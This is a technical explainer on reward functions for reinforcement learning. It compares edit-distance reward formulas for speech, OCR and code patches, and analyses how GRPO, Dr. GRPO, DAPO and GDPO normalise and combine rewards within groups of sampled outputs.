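Other designers limit the reward's range with a smooth function instead of a cutoff. For speech synthesis, *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 − tanh(3 × CER). Because tanh rises from 0 and levels off towards 1, this reward stays between 0 and 1 however bad the output is. For a ByteDance speech synthesiser, *SwanVoice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses exp(−WER), which has the same range but falls more gently.

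Another option is to divide the edit distance by the length of the longer sequence. This fraction cannot exceed 1, because the program can always turn the shorter sequence into the longer one by replacing each word and inserting the rest. One minus the fraction therefore stays between 0 and 1 without clipping. *Infinity-Parser* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this form to train a model that transcribes scanned documents.

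Meta researchers have used a similarity score for code that comes from SequenceMatcher, part of Python's standard library. SequenceMatcher finds the longest run that two sequences share, repeats the search on each side of that run, and returns twice the number of matched items divided by the sequences' combined length.

Suppose the reference is "the cat sat on the mat". One output leaves out the second "the", another is empty, and a third gives the whole sentence and then repeats "the mat" five more times, which makes 16 words with 10 insertions. The table shows scores for all three, counted in words even for forms that their designers apply to characters or speech sounds.

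| Reward | One word missing | Empty output | Sentence plus "the mat" five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus WER | −0.17 | −1 | −1.67 |
| 1 minus WER | 0.83 | 0 | −0.67 |
| Minus the edit count | −1 | −6 | −10 |
| 1 minus WER, clipped at 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 − tanh(3 × WER) | 0.54 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| exp(−WER) | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 1 − edits / longer length | 0.83 | 0 | 0.375 |
| SequenceMatcher | 0.91 | 0 | 0.55 |

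All eight forms rank the output with one missing word highest, but they differ in how much they deduct for a single error. The tanh form deducts almost half the reward for one error in six words, and at a WER of 0.5 the reward is only 0.1. Most of its range therefore separates good outputs from very good ones, which suits a synthesiser whose CER is already a few per cent. The exponential form still gives an empty output a reward of 0.37.

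### Whether padding beats silence

The formulas differ more seriously on the other two outputs, the padded sentence and the empty one. The raw count and any unclipped form that divides by the reference's length rank the padded sentence lower. Clipping gives both the same reward. Dividing by the longer of the two lengths ranks the padded sentence higher, at 0.375 against 0, and so does SequenceMatcher, which divides by the sum of the lengths.

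This reversal holds whenever the padding is longer than the reference. If a policy writes all N words of the reference correctly and then adds k more, 1 minus WER is 1 − k/N, which is negative when k is greater than N. Dividing by the longer length instead gives a score of N/(N + k), which shrinks as k grows but always stays above 0, the score for silence. With six correct words followed by 600 extra ones, the first form gives −99 and the second about 0.01.

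A correct transcript scores 1 under both divisors, and padding never scores higher. The choice of divisor matters when the algorithm has only flawed rollouts to rank. An output that stops after "the cat" has four deletions and scores 0.33 with either divisor. The looping output scores higher than that when the divisor is the longer length, but a full point lower when it is the reference's length.

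The right ranking depends on the use. Somebody digitising an archive would rather have a page with a repeated footer than a blank one, while live captions that loop are worse than captions that stop. Since runaway text is a common failure of recognisers built on language models, the reference's length seems the safer divisor for speech. However, it leaves the reward without a lower limit, and clipping the reward at 0 removes most of the protection against runaway text. The Fun-ASR report describes a separate penalty that grows with the length of the hallucinated text, so a long hallucination can still receive a lower total reward than a short one.

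The reward for LlamaIndex's document model OCRia-1 still divides by the longer length, and it handles padding separately. In *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026) multiply the edit score and six other content scores by a factor that depends on the output's length. The factor is 1 for outputs of about the right length, starts to fall when the output is about one and a half times as long as the reference, and reaches 0 at about four times. If the policy correctly transcribes a 2,000-character page and then adds 4,000 characters of junk, the edit score alone would be 0.33. The length factor of about 0.49 reduces it to 0.16, and a separate penalty for excess length applies in full.

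They reduce the credit for short outputs but impose no penalty, warning that a penalty could give an empty page a higher reward than half a page of correct text. Their tests also showed that an empty answer accidentally received a quarter of the total reward, because some parts of the reward returned a middling score when there was nothing to compare. Those parts must now return 0.

### Cleaning the text before counting

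The edit count also depends on how the program processes the two texts before comparing them. If it compares raw strings, "The cat sat on the mat." and "the cat sat on the mat" differ in two of six words, because of the capital letter and the full stop. The WER is then 0.33 for a transcript with every word right. Designers therefore usually convert both texts to a common form first, as the exact-match checkers do. Tjandra, Sakti and Nakamura (2017), in *Sequence-to-Sequence ASR Optimization via Reinforcement Learning*, reduced all their text to 32 symbols, so that capital letters and commas could not cause errors. The symbols were the 26 lower-case letters, the apostrophe, full stop, dash and space, and markers for noise and the end of the sentence.

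Numbers need a consistent style. If the reference has "it costs twenty five dollars" and the output has "it costs $25", the program counts one substitution and two deletions in five words, a WER of 0.6 for a correct answer. Inverse text normalisation turns spoken forms such as "twenty five" into written ones such as "25". The Fun-ASR team applied it to the labels for its pre-training data. Li and colleagues switched it off when they transcribed recordings for their synthesiser, to keep the text closer to what the speaker pronounced. Either convention works if the output and the reference both follow it. Otherwise, the policy loses reward for a difference in style and will learn to copy the style of the reference.

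Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words. A program that splits text at spaces would treat a whole Chinese sentence as one word, so a single wrong character would give a WER of 1, and the graded reward would turn into exact match. Counting characters, as CER does, avoids this. Liu and colleagues evaluate their synthesiser with WER for English and CER for Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

Mathematical formulas also need converting to a standard form. *Diffusion Drafts, AR Verifies* (2026), which describes a faster way to read text from images, does this before measuring the formulas' edit similarity, and lowers the score if the output is malformed.

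A reward cannot train a policy on anything that the program deletes when it cleans the text before scoring. If the program strips punctuation from both the output and the reference, a policy loses no reward by leaving out every comma, so anyone who wants readable transcripts must reward punctuation in another way.

### A recogniser inside the rule

A program can't count edits between a sound wave and a sentence, so a speech synthesiser's output must be transcribed first. In Liu and colleagues' method, the policy generates eight spoken versions of a sentence, and Whisper-large-v3, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, transcribes each one. The program then computes the character error rate (CER) between each transcript and the original sentence.

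The arithmetic is a fixed rule, but the recogniser is a neural network that learned from data, so the usual argument for rules over learned reward models applies only to the arithmetic. The recogniser doesn't change during training, but it can still misidentify sounds unlike those it learned from.

The speech recogniser's mistakes also count against the policy. When Liu and colleagues ran recordings of real people through the recognisers they used for evaluation, the error rate was 1.33% for Chinese, 2.10% for English, 7.43% for Korean and 8.53% for Japanese. A synthesiser that spoke exactly like a person would therefore still lose some reward. After training, one of their models reached 1.07% in Chinese, below the human figure, but a lower error rate doesn't mean that its speech sounded more natural than a person's.

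Because CER depends only on the transcript, two recordings that give the same text get the same CER, even if one is clear and the other barely intelligible. In most of the roughly 8,000 synthesised clips that Liu and colleagues analysed, the CER reward was already at its maximum of 1. They therefore added a confidence reward, which falls when the recogniser assigns a lower probability to the correct text. They combine the two rewards with a weighted harmonic mean, which a single low value pulls down sharply. If the CER reward is 0.1 and the confidence reward is 0.9, their weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give about 0.16, whereas an ordinary weighted average would give 0.42.

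Li and colleagues instead used a recogniser that outputs speech sounds. Many Chinese characters have more than one pronunciation, and many sound alike, so a recogniser that outputs characters can produce the wrong one for a correctly spoken syllable, or use context to produce the intended one despite a mispronunciation. The program joins each sound to its tone, removes punctuation and silences, and counts edits between the result and the correct pronunciation of the text, so the right syllable in the wrong tone is an error. The reward is the average of exp(−WER) on these units and another neural network's measure of how closely the voice resembles the speaker it is meant to copy.

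### Pages and patches

Document transcription needs no recogniser, because the policy's output is already text. But Rangapur and colleagues object that a single distance for a whole page cannot show which cell of a table is wrong. The distance also does not reflect how much an error matters. On a page of 2,000 characters, changing $4,000 to $9,000 lowers the reward by 0.0005, the same as getting one letter wrong in "the".

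Wang and colleagues supplement the edit distance with two other scores. Their program pairs paragraphs of the output with paragraphs of the reference and averages the edit similarity over the pairs. It then adds a count reward, which falls as the number of paragraphs departs from the reference's, and an order reward, which falls with each pair of paragraphs in the wrong order. The average over matched pairs leaves out paragraphs that the policy invented or skipped, so the count reward has to penalise those. The count reward divides the difference in the number of paragraphs by the reference's number, so it is negative when the output has more than twice as many paragraphs as the reference. This provides some of the protection against padding that is lost when the edit distance is divided by the longer length, but only if the padding comes as separate paragraphs.

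On the English pages of OmniDocBench, a collection of varied document pages, the untrained model had an overall edit distance of 0.220, where lower is better. Training with the edit reward alone reduced this to 0.169. Adding the count reward reduced it to 0.159, and then adding the order reward reduced it to 0.141. The count and order rewards check structure, not spelling, yet they improved a score that is mostly edit distance.

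*MinerU2.5-Pro* (2026) describes a document model whose rewards use edit distance for ordinary text and specialised measures for formulas and tables. The table measure, TEDS, counts edits to the tree of rows and cells instead of edits to a string.

Code is a harder case for resemblance, since two programs can look different and do the same thing. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, the Meta work that uses SequenceMatcher, trained a model on bug reports from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The policy reads a report and the full contents of the relevant files, reasons about the fault, and writes its changes as search-and-replace edits. The program converts these edits into a patch, the standard format for a set of code changes, and compares it with the patch that the developers actually accepted:

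- if the output breaks the required format, the reward is −1;
- otherwise, the reward is the SequenceMatcher similarity of the two patches, from 0 to 1.

Because of the penalty, a badly formatted output scores lower than a well-formed patch that has nothing in common with the correct one. This mattered because the starting model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, produced correctly formatted edits only 12.2% of the time. After training, it did so 95.6% of the time.

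Wei and colleagues chose similarity because running real projects is expensive and many lack a working test environment. Comparing text lets them use millions of past changes without running any of them. They acknowledge that the reward may discourage a different fix that works equally well. A patch that copies the developers' version except for one reversed comparison would also score close to 1, but might fix nothing. In both cases the program computes the similarity correctly, so the specification error is the choice to check similarity.

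### The older speech research

Speech researchers were training against edit distance well before anyone used the term RLVR. The usual training method raises the probability of each correct word or letter in turn. Researchers wanted an alternative because this doesn't always reduce word errors, which are what users judge a recogniser by. Minimum-word-error training targets those errors directly. *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025), a survey, describes it as a second stage that follows ordinary training.

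Prabhavalkar, Sainath and colleagues (2017), in *Minimum Word Error Rate Training for Attention-based Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, give a clear version from Google. If W(y) is the number of word errors in a transcript y, and P(y) is the probability that the model gives it, the quantity to minimise is the expected number of errors:

expected errors = sum over all transcripts y of P(y) × W(y)

There are too many possible transcripts to sum over, so training uses only a few. One method samples them at random from the model, as RLVR does. Training then makes a transcript more likely if its W(y) is below the average for the samples and less likely if it is above, by an amount that depends on the difference.

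This is the same as the first half of GRPO's advantage calculation, with minus the error count as the reward and the sample average as the baseline. *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (Novosad, 2026) sets out the correspondence formally, and the Fun-ASR report also notes the similarity. GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a precedent too, in the work of Tjandra and colleagues, who normalised rewards across up to 15 sampled transcripts in 2017.

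Tjandra and colleagues also spread the reward over the transcript. After each new character, their program measures the change in edit distance to the full reference and rewards the character if the distance fell. These rewards add up to the reference's length minus the final edit distance, so the total is the familiar score and only its timing differs. On the smaller of their two datasets of newspaper text read aloud, the character error rate fell from 17.68% with ordinary training to 15.46% with a single reward at the end, and to 13.90% with the best version of the character-by-character reward.

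Sampling transcripts at random during training had worked for others, including in *Optimizing expected word error rate via sampling for speech recognition* (2017), which reports gains on two recognition tasks. When Prabhavalkar and colleagues tried it, the expected number of errors fell by about half, but the single transcript that the finished system would output got worse. They suspected this was because random sampling includes unlikely transcripts, while the finished system searches for the most likely one. Using the model's top few candidates instead solved the problem and gave a modest improvement in WER on Google voice searches, from 8.1% to 7.5%. They also had to start from a model with ordinary training and keep a little of the ordinary objective.

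Novosad shows how minimum-word-error training can fail on a recogniser that is already very good. Each of four attempts raised its WER by 6.18 to 8.90 percentage points. The model transcribed its training recordings almost perfectly, so always choosing its best candidate would have improved its WER on them by only 0.007 points. Novosad argues that the updates followed noise because the candidates differed so little. That may not be the whole explanation, since a second recogniser with about 106 times as much room for improvement also got slightly worse.

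## What happens to the scores when they are compared within a group?

GRPO reinforces a transcript that scores 0.83 if the others in its group scored 0.7, and discourages it if they scored 0.9. Earlier algorithms such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) compare a score with a prediction from a critic, a second neural network trained alongside the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, replaces the critic with a baseline calculated from the group's scores, so training needs far fewer computing resources.

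For a rollout with reward r, the advantage is

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Programs usually add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero; *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) uses 0.0001. Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage.

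### Right-or-wrong rewards

Suppose every reward is 0 or 1 and a share p of the group is right. The mean is then p. A right answer lies 1 − p above it and a wrong answer lies p below it, so the average squared distance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Dividing each distance by the square root of that gives

right answer: (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

wrong answer: −p / √(p(1 − p)) = −√(p/(1 − p))

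For a group of eight:

| Right answers | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

A rare success gets a large positive advantage, and a rare failure gets a large negative one, even when the rare score is a mistake by the checker. In the multiplication example, the four rollouts that boxed 408 would each get an advantage of 1. If the answer key wrongly had 418, the two rollouts that boxed 418 would each get 1.73.

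Some programs divide by G − 1 instead of G when they compute the standard deviation, where G is the number of rollouts in the group. The only right answer in a group of eight then gets an advantage of 2.47 instead of 2.65. Every advantage in a group of eight shrinks by the same factor, so the choice works like a slightly lower learning rate. The figures here use G unless stated otherwise.

When all eight answers are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. The same happens when all eight are wrong. The policy learns nothing from such a group, however hard the question, because there is no difference between the rollouts to reinforce. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call these silent groups. They prove that for 0/1 rewards the update from one question has a simple form:

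update = standard deviation × (average direction of the right rollouts − average direction of the wrong ones)

A rollout's direction here is the change to the policy that would make that rollout more likely. The last column of the table therefore also gives the strength of the update. The update is strongest when the group is evenly split between right and wrong answers, and about two thirds as strong when one answer in eight is right. The proof covers the first update after sampling and leaves out GRPO's limits on how far the policy can move.

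If the policy's true success rate on a question is q, the chance that a group of G answers is silent, meaning all right or all wrong, is q^G + (1 − q)^G. A group of eight is silent 66% of the time on a question the policy solves 5% of the time, and less than 1% of the time on one it solves half the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 problems from Big-Math, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts at each. They found that 44% of groups would be silent with eight rollouts per group, and 17% with 64. On 11.2% of the problems, the model succeeded in either all of its attempts or none, so under the formula those groups would be silent at any size. Drawing groups of eight from the recorded attempts gave 43% silent groups, close to the formula's 44%.

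### Graded rewards

A group provides no training signal only when all its scores are exactly equal, so a graded reward produces fewer such groups. But dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the differences between scores, which is much of what a graded reward adds.

Suppose four transcripts of a 100-word recording have WERs of 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.11, and the reward is minus WER. The mean reward is −0.1025 and the standard deviation is 0.0043, so the three better transcripts each get an advantage of 0.58 and the last gets −1.73. Three right answers and one wrong answer to a mathematics problem would get the same advantages, so training pushes the policy away from one extra error in a hundred words as strongly as from the wrong answer.

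Dividing by the standard deviation can be useful late in training, when a recogniser is already good and the remaining differences between scores are small. It is risky when those differences are noise, for instance if the extra "error" is a word that the human transcriber misheard. Novosad blamed such noise for the failure of minimum-word-error training on an accurate recogniser, and the division would enlarge it.

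One very bad output has the opposite effect. If the WERs are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 20, the last perhaps because the recogniser wrote a hundred words for a five-word recording, the standard deviation is 8.6 and the advantages are 0.59, 0.58, 0.57 and −1.73. Training teaches the policy to avoid the fourth output but barely distinguishes between the other three, reinforcing the transcript with a WER of 0.3 almost as strongly as the one with 0.1. Without the fourth output, the other three would get advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22.

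Clipping the reward (1 minus WER) at a floor of 0 helps here, because the four advantages become 0.85, 0.57, 0.28 and −1.70. The runaway output still comes last by a wide margin, and the other three are distinct again. However, if every output in a group has a WER of 1 or more, all the rewards are 0 and the group provides no learning signal.

Small groups lose even more information. With two rollouts, the better one always gets 1 and the worse one −1, however large the gap between them. *Diarization-Guided Qwen-ASR Adaptation for Multilingual Two-Speaker Conversational Speech* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained a speech recogniser this way, sampling two transcripts per recording and dividing by the standard deviation. Its reward was 1 minus the error rate, with deductions for repetition and wrong length, and a score of −1 for hallucinated text. By the formula, a hallucination paired with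 a good transcript gets the same advantage as a transcript with one extra error, because the graded reward only determines which transcript scores higher. Reinforcement learning lowered the average error rate from 23.78% to 23.70%, but the experiment doesn't show whether the gain was so small because of the small groups.

### Why WER and the edit count should give the same result

Adding a constant to every reward in a group raises the mean by the same constant, so the distances from the mean don't change. Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies both the distances and the standard deviation by that number, so it cancels when the distances are divided by the standard deviation. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes training on rewards of 1 and −1, which give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.

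For the same reason, three of the eight speech rewards compared earlier give the same advantages under GRPO: minus WER, 1 minus WER and minus the edit count. Within a group, they differ only by a constant or by a fixed factor, the reference's length. With a 100-word reference, WERs of 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.11 correspond to 10, 10, 10 and 11 edits. Under all three rewards, the advantage is 0.58 for each of the first three outputs and −1.73 for the fourth. Clipping, tanh, the exponential and division by the longer length change the relative spacing between outputs' rewards, so they give different advantages.

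Yet Shivakumar and colleagues report different results for WER and the edit count, including error rates of 20.0% and 22.84% on one set of meeting recordings, even though their formula for the advantage divides by the standard deviation. They expected the edit count to concentrate training on outputs that differ drastically from the reference, but it could not do this if the reference's length cancels.

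The paper lists "reward scaling" among the settings varied but doesn't give the setting behind each result, so any explanation is an inference. If the term means division by the standard deviation, and this was off for these runs, the two rewards really would differ. If the division was on, the difference must have another cause. One possibility is chance, because the policy samples its rollouts at random and two runs with identical settings can give different results.

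### Dr. GRPO and the return of reference length

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that two of GRPO's divisions distort training. Their version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes both.

Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, so a single right answer in a group of eight gets 0.875 and each wrong one gets −0.125. In Bay and Yearick's terms, the strength of the update is then the standard deviation squared. A group with one right answer in eight has 44% of the strength of an evenly split group, compared with 66% under GRPO. GRPO therefore gives relatively more weight to questions that the policy nearly always or nearly never solves, which Liu, Chen and colleagues call a question-level difficulty bias.

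The other is division by response length. GRPO averages over the tokens in each rollout before it averages over rollouts. If two wrong answers of 200 and 2,000 tokens both have an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.005 in the short answer and only −0.0005 in the long one. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and it favours short right answers over long ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, although the PPO formula doesn't include it.

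One experiment compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition problems, using the Math-Verify checker. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped rising. With Dr. GRPO they did not, and wrong answers to the test questions were much shorter. This suggests that some of the growth in response length, which had often been taken as a sign of deeper reasoning, was an artefact. But Dr. GRPO removes both the division by response length and the division by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of the standard deviation alone.

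For graded rewards, leaving out the division by the standard deviation preserves the size of the differences between rewards. The three transcripts with a WER of 0.10 now get an advantage of 0.0025 each, and the one with 0.11 gets −0.0075. These are a hundredth of what three right answers and one wrong one would get. This is a problem for rewards without a lower limit. In the group with a WER of 20, the runaway transcript gets an advantage of −14.85 and could outweigh dozens of ordinary groups in the same batch. A designer who drops the division should probably clip the reward or otherwise limit its range.

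Without division by the group's standard deviation, the length of the reference also matters again if the reward is minus the edit count. Suppose one recording has 10 words and another has 100, and each has two transcripts with WERs of 0.1 and 0.2. With the division, the advantages are 1 and −1 for both recordings, whether the reward is minus WER or minus the edit count. Without it, minus WER gives 0.05 and −0.05 for both. Minus the edit count gives 0.5 and −0.5 for the short recording but 5 and −5 for the long one, which then counts ten times as much.

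Length matters too when the program normalises over a whole batch instead of a group, and when it adds a fixed-size term to the reward. For example, a format bonus of 1 offsets one wrong word if the rest of the reward is minus the edit count, but it offsets a transcript with every word wrong if the rest is minus WER.

### Discarding the silent groups

*DAPO* keeps the division by the standard deviation but removes the groups that give no training signal. Its method, called dynamic sampling, discards every question whose rollouts are all right or all wrong and draws new questions until the batch is full. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B with 512 questions per batch and 16 rollouts per question. Plain GRPO scored 30% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The team then added its changes one at a time, and the last, dynamic sampling, raised the score from 42% to 50%. *DAPO* also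 fixes the length problem in a different way, by averaging over all the tokens in the batch so that a token counts the same in a short response as in a long one.

Dynamic sampling discards many of the rollouts the policy generates. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a model for Chinese school mathematics, reports generating up to three to nine times more samples per batch. The DAPO team argue that the extra rollouts need not slow training, because the longest responses take up most of the generation time. The team also reached the same accuracy sooner with dynamic sampling than without it.

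*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports less success with dynamic sampling. Accuracy peaked at around step 75 and was then lower than without dynamic sampling. The paper's explanation is that the filter can remove all the right answers to a question and leave only inferior ones. DAPO's published rule cannot do that, since it keeps or discards whole groups, so the result may come from a different implementation.

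*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes a more persuasive criticism. With a fixed group size, hard questions are likely to produce silent groups, which the filter removes, so training concentrates on questions of medium difficulty. The filter doesn't cause this neglect of hard questions, since plain GRPO learns nothing from silent groups either, but it leaves the problem unsolved. The alternative is to take more samples for the hard questions. Bay and Yearick calculate that a question with a 50% success rate needs 11 rollouts to give, on average, 95% of the update that a very large group would give, while a question with a 5% success rate needs 69.

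Bay and Yearick also compared the three methods in a simulation. Each of its 6,000 "questions" was a single adjustable success probability, with starting values drawn from Big-Math. After 150 steps, GRPO had raised the hardest quarter to an average success rate of 0.99, against 0.88 for Dr. GRPO. DAPO got there fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. This fits the claim that GRPO's division favours hard questions. However, Dr. GRPO's update is never more than half the size of GRPO's at the same learning rate, so some of the gap may reflect smaller steps. The simulated questions also share no skills, so the results can't show whether giving hard questions more weight makes a language model better at new ones.

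### Adding several rewards together

Many designs combine a main reward with others, such as a format or length reward, usually by adding them up and computing one advantage from the total. This causes problems when every answer in a group gets the same main reward. *EFRame* (2025) describes the case where every answer is wrong and only a length reward varies. Suppose four wrong answers score 0, 0, 0 and 0.01, the last because it is slightly shorter. The shorter answer gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as the only right answer in a group of four would get. The policy then learns to write short wrong answers, even though the designer made the length reward tiny to prevent this.

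Conflicting rewards can have a similar effect. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) explains that they can cancel in the total, which shrinks the standard deviation and magnifies the remaining differences. For example, three right answers might each score 1 for correctness and 0, 0 and 0.01 for brevity, while a wrong answer scores 0 for correctness and 1 for brevity. The totals are 1, 1, 1.01 and 1, so two of the right answers get the same advantage as the wrong one, −0.58.

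Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, raise another objection, that adding first makes different situations look alike. With two rollouts and two 0/1 rewards, the totals could be 0 and 1, or 0 and 2. Either way the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 (they divide by G − 1), though in the second case the better rollout won on both counts. Their method, GDPO, reverses the order of the steps:

1. Compute a separate advantage for each reward within the group.
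2. Add these advantages, with weights if the designer wants them.
3. Normalise the sums over the whole batch, so that extra rewards don't make the updates larger.

Before the last step, the rollout that won on both criteria now gets 1.41, and the one that won on only one gets 0.71.

*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that, in general, if the program adds the rewards before comparing scores within the group, any two mixtures of rewards with the same weighted total get the same advantage. This is a fault only if the designer did not intend equal totals to count equally. A designer who deliberately chose the weights so that one unit of format reward is worth exactly one unit of accuracy reward would want this result.

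Normalising each reward separately also gives them all a similar influence, including those that should have little. Suppose four transcripts have 10, 20, 30 and 40 errors, and only the last has the correct format.

| Errors | Format reward | Advantage if the program adds first | Sum of separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.36 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.44 | −0.13 |
| 30 | 0 | −0.48 | −1.02 |
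| 40 | 1 | −1.31 | 0.39 |

Adding the rewards before normalising them leaves the format reward with almost no effect, because the edit counts are so much larger. Normalising each reward separately lifts the worst transcript to second place. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a compromise that normalises the rewards separately but prevents a secondary reward from moving a rollout the main reward disfavours above one it favours. In this example, the transcript with 40 errors would have to stay below the one with 20.

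Normalising each reward separately has other limits. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* shows that correlated rewards reinforce each other when summed. Rewarding both WER and CER, for example, would largely count the same mistakes twice. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly, and that conflicting rewards still interfere with one another in the update.

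In Liu, Dong and colleagues' experiments, GDPO usually did better than GRPO, which adds the rewards first, but the margins varied. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the output had the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO.

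They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, and the correct-format rate was 0%, which they attribute to unstable training. Another possible reason, though only an inference, is that when all the rollouts in a group are equally correct, they differ only in format, and dividing by the standard deviation turns that difference into a full-sized advantage. Without the division, a difference in format produces a smaller advantage than a difference in correctness, because the correctness reward has a range six times as wide. The amplification that is harmful in *EFRame*'s example may be how the model learned the format here.

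The mathematics experiments combined a reward for correctness with one for staying under 4,000 tokens. The smallest model scored 29.8% on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination before training, 29.4% after training with GDPO and 23.1% after training with GRPO. GDPO thus roughly preserved the model's accuracy while cutting the share of overlong responses from 91.5% to 6.5%. For a larger model, the two methods performed almost equally on easier problems.

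Changing the reward sometimes mattered more than changing the normalisation. Reducing the weight of the length reward to three quarters or a half barely affected how often responses exceeded the length limit. Giving the length reward only to correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy with GDPO from 53.1% to 57.7%, though more responses exceeded the limit. This condition also removes *EFRame*'s problem, since no response gets a length reward in a group where every answer is wrong.

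### Are the advantages biased on hard and easy questions?

The group's mean is only an estimate of how often the policy solves a question. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the advantage calculated from this mean with the advantage calculated from the true success rate. If the policy solves a question 5% of the time, a right answer should get an advantage of 1 − 0.05, or 0.95, before any division. But a group of eight rollouts can affect training only if it contains at least one right answer, so its mean is at least 0.125 and the right answer gets at most 0.875. On easy questions the estimated advantage is too high, so wrong answers get too small a penalty.

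Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't correct this. A single right answer in a group of eight gets 2.65, but using the true success rate of 5% would give √(0.95/0.05), or 4.36. Yang and colleagues prove that the error is always in this direction when the success rate is below 1/G, where G is the group size. They also show that graded rewards can have the same bias if training uses only groups whose scores differ by more than some threshold.

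The bias exists only among the groups that are not silent. Across all groups, the mean-centred advantage is correct on average, because the silent groups have the opposite bias. In a group of eight failures, for example, each wrong answer gets 0 when it should get −0.05. Gupta and Joshi summarise the finding without saying that it applies only to non-silent groups, which makes it sound like a general flaw in group averages. Bay and Yearick show that subtracting the group's mean is equivalent, apart from a constant factor of (G − 1)/G, to comparing each rollout with the average of the others, which is an unbiased method. For a group of eight, the factor is 7/8 for both hard and easy questions.

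This also explains an apparent contradiction. Liu, Chen and colleagues say that GRPO gives hard questions too much weight, while Yang and colleagues say that it gives right answers to hard questions too little. Liu, Chen and colleagues judge GRPO against the goal of raising average accuracy, which dividing by the standard deviation distorts. Yang and colleagues judge it against the advantage a right answer would get if it were calculated from the true success rate, given that the group is mixed. Both can be correct, but they recommend opposite changes.

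Yang and colleagues' remedy keeps a running estimate of the policy's overall success rate. On questions where the policy appears to do worse than this, it increases the advantage of right answers and shrinks the penalty for wrong ones, and on easier questions it does the opposite. The remedy raised a four-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on five mathematics tests from 46.5% to 48.7% with GRPO, and from 46.8% to 49.5% with DAPO. Across three models, almost all the individual scores improved. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proposes a similar boost for rare right answers within DAPO's dynamic sampling.

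The gains are good evidence that extra weight on hard questions helps these models, but weaker evidence that the bias was limiting their performance. Using a fixed threshold between hard and easy questions instead of the running estimate gave 47.8% to 48.1%, more than half of the improvement. Giving rare successes more weight could help even if the original advantages were unbiased, because those successes are examples of something the policy can't yet do reliably.

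## When does partial credit teach more than exact match?

With an exact-match reward, the policy learns nothing until it first succeeds by chance, because until then all the answers in each group get the same reward. An edit-distance reward can rank failures from the start, but it also gives credit for near misses that may be worthless. For example, a ten-digit telephone number with one wrong digit scores 90%, even though it doesn't reach the right person.

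### Teaching a model one line from a film

Clay and colleagues measured this trade-off with their film-quotation task. The policy must write "life is like a box of chocolates you never know what youre gonna get". The exact-match reward is 1 if the output contains the line, and extra text can reduce it to no less than 0.5. The graded reward is 1 minus the edit distance in characters divided by the length of the longer string. They tried both rewards on four Qwen models that differ in how often they already produce the line.

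| Model | Before training | After exact match | After edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% |

Partial credit helped the two models in the middle rows. In groups of eight, a model that succeeds 0.48% of the time would produce the line in about one group in 26, and it would learn almost nothing from the other groups under exact match. Edit distance gives a higher reward to an output that starts with "life is like" than to an unrelated sentence, so almost every group contains something to reinforce. Qwen2-7B didn't need partial credit. At its 3.52% success rate, about one group in four would contain a success, and training with exact match brought rapid improvement after a plateau of about 40 steps.

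Qwen3-8B never produced the line in 10,000 samples, and neither reward taught it to do so. Both rewards also failed on versions of the four models that the researchers had first trained to avoid the line. Clay and colleagues conclude that a dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour to which the original model gives almost no probability. In the film task, edit distance made a rare output common but did not produce one that was absent, which supports a weaker claim.

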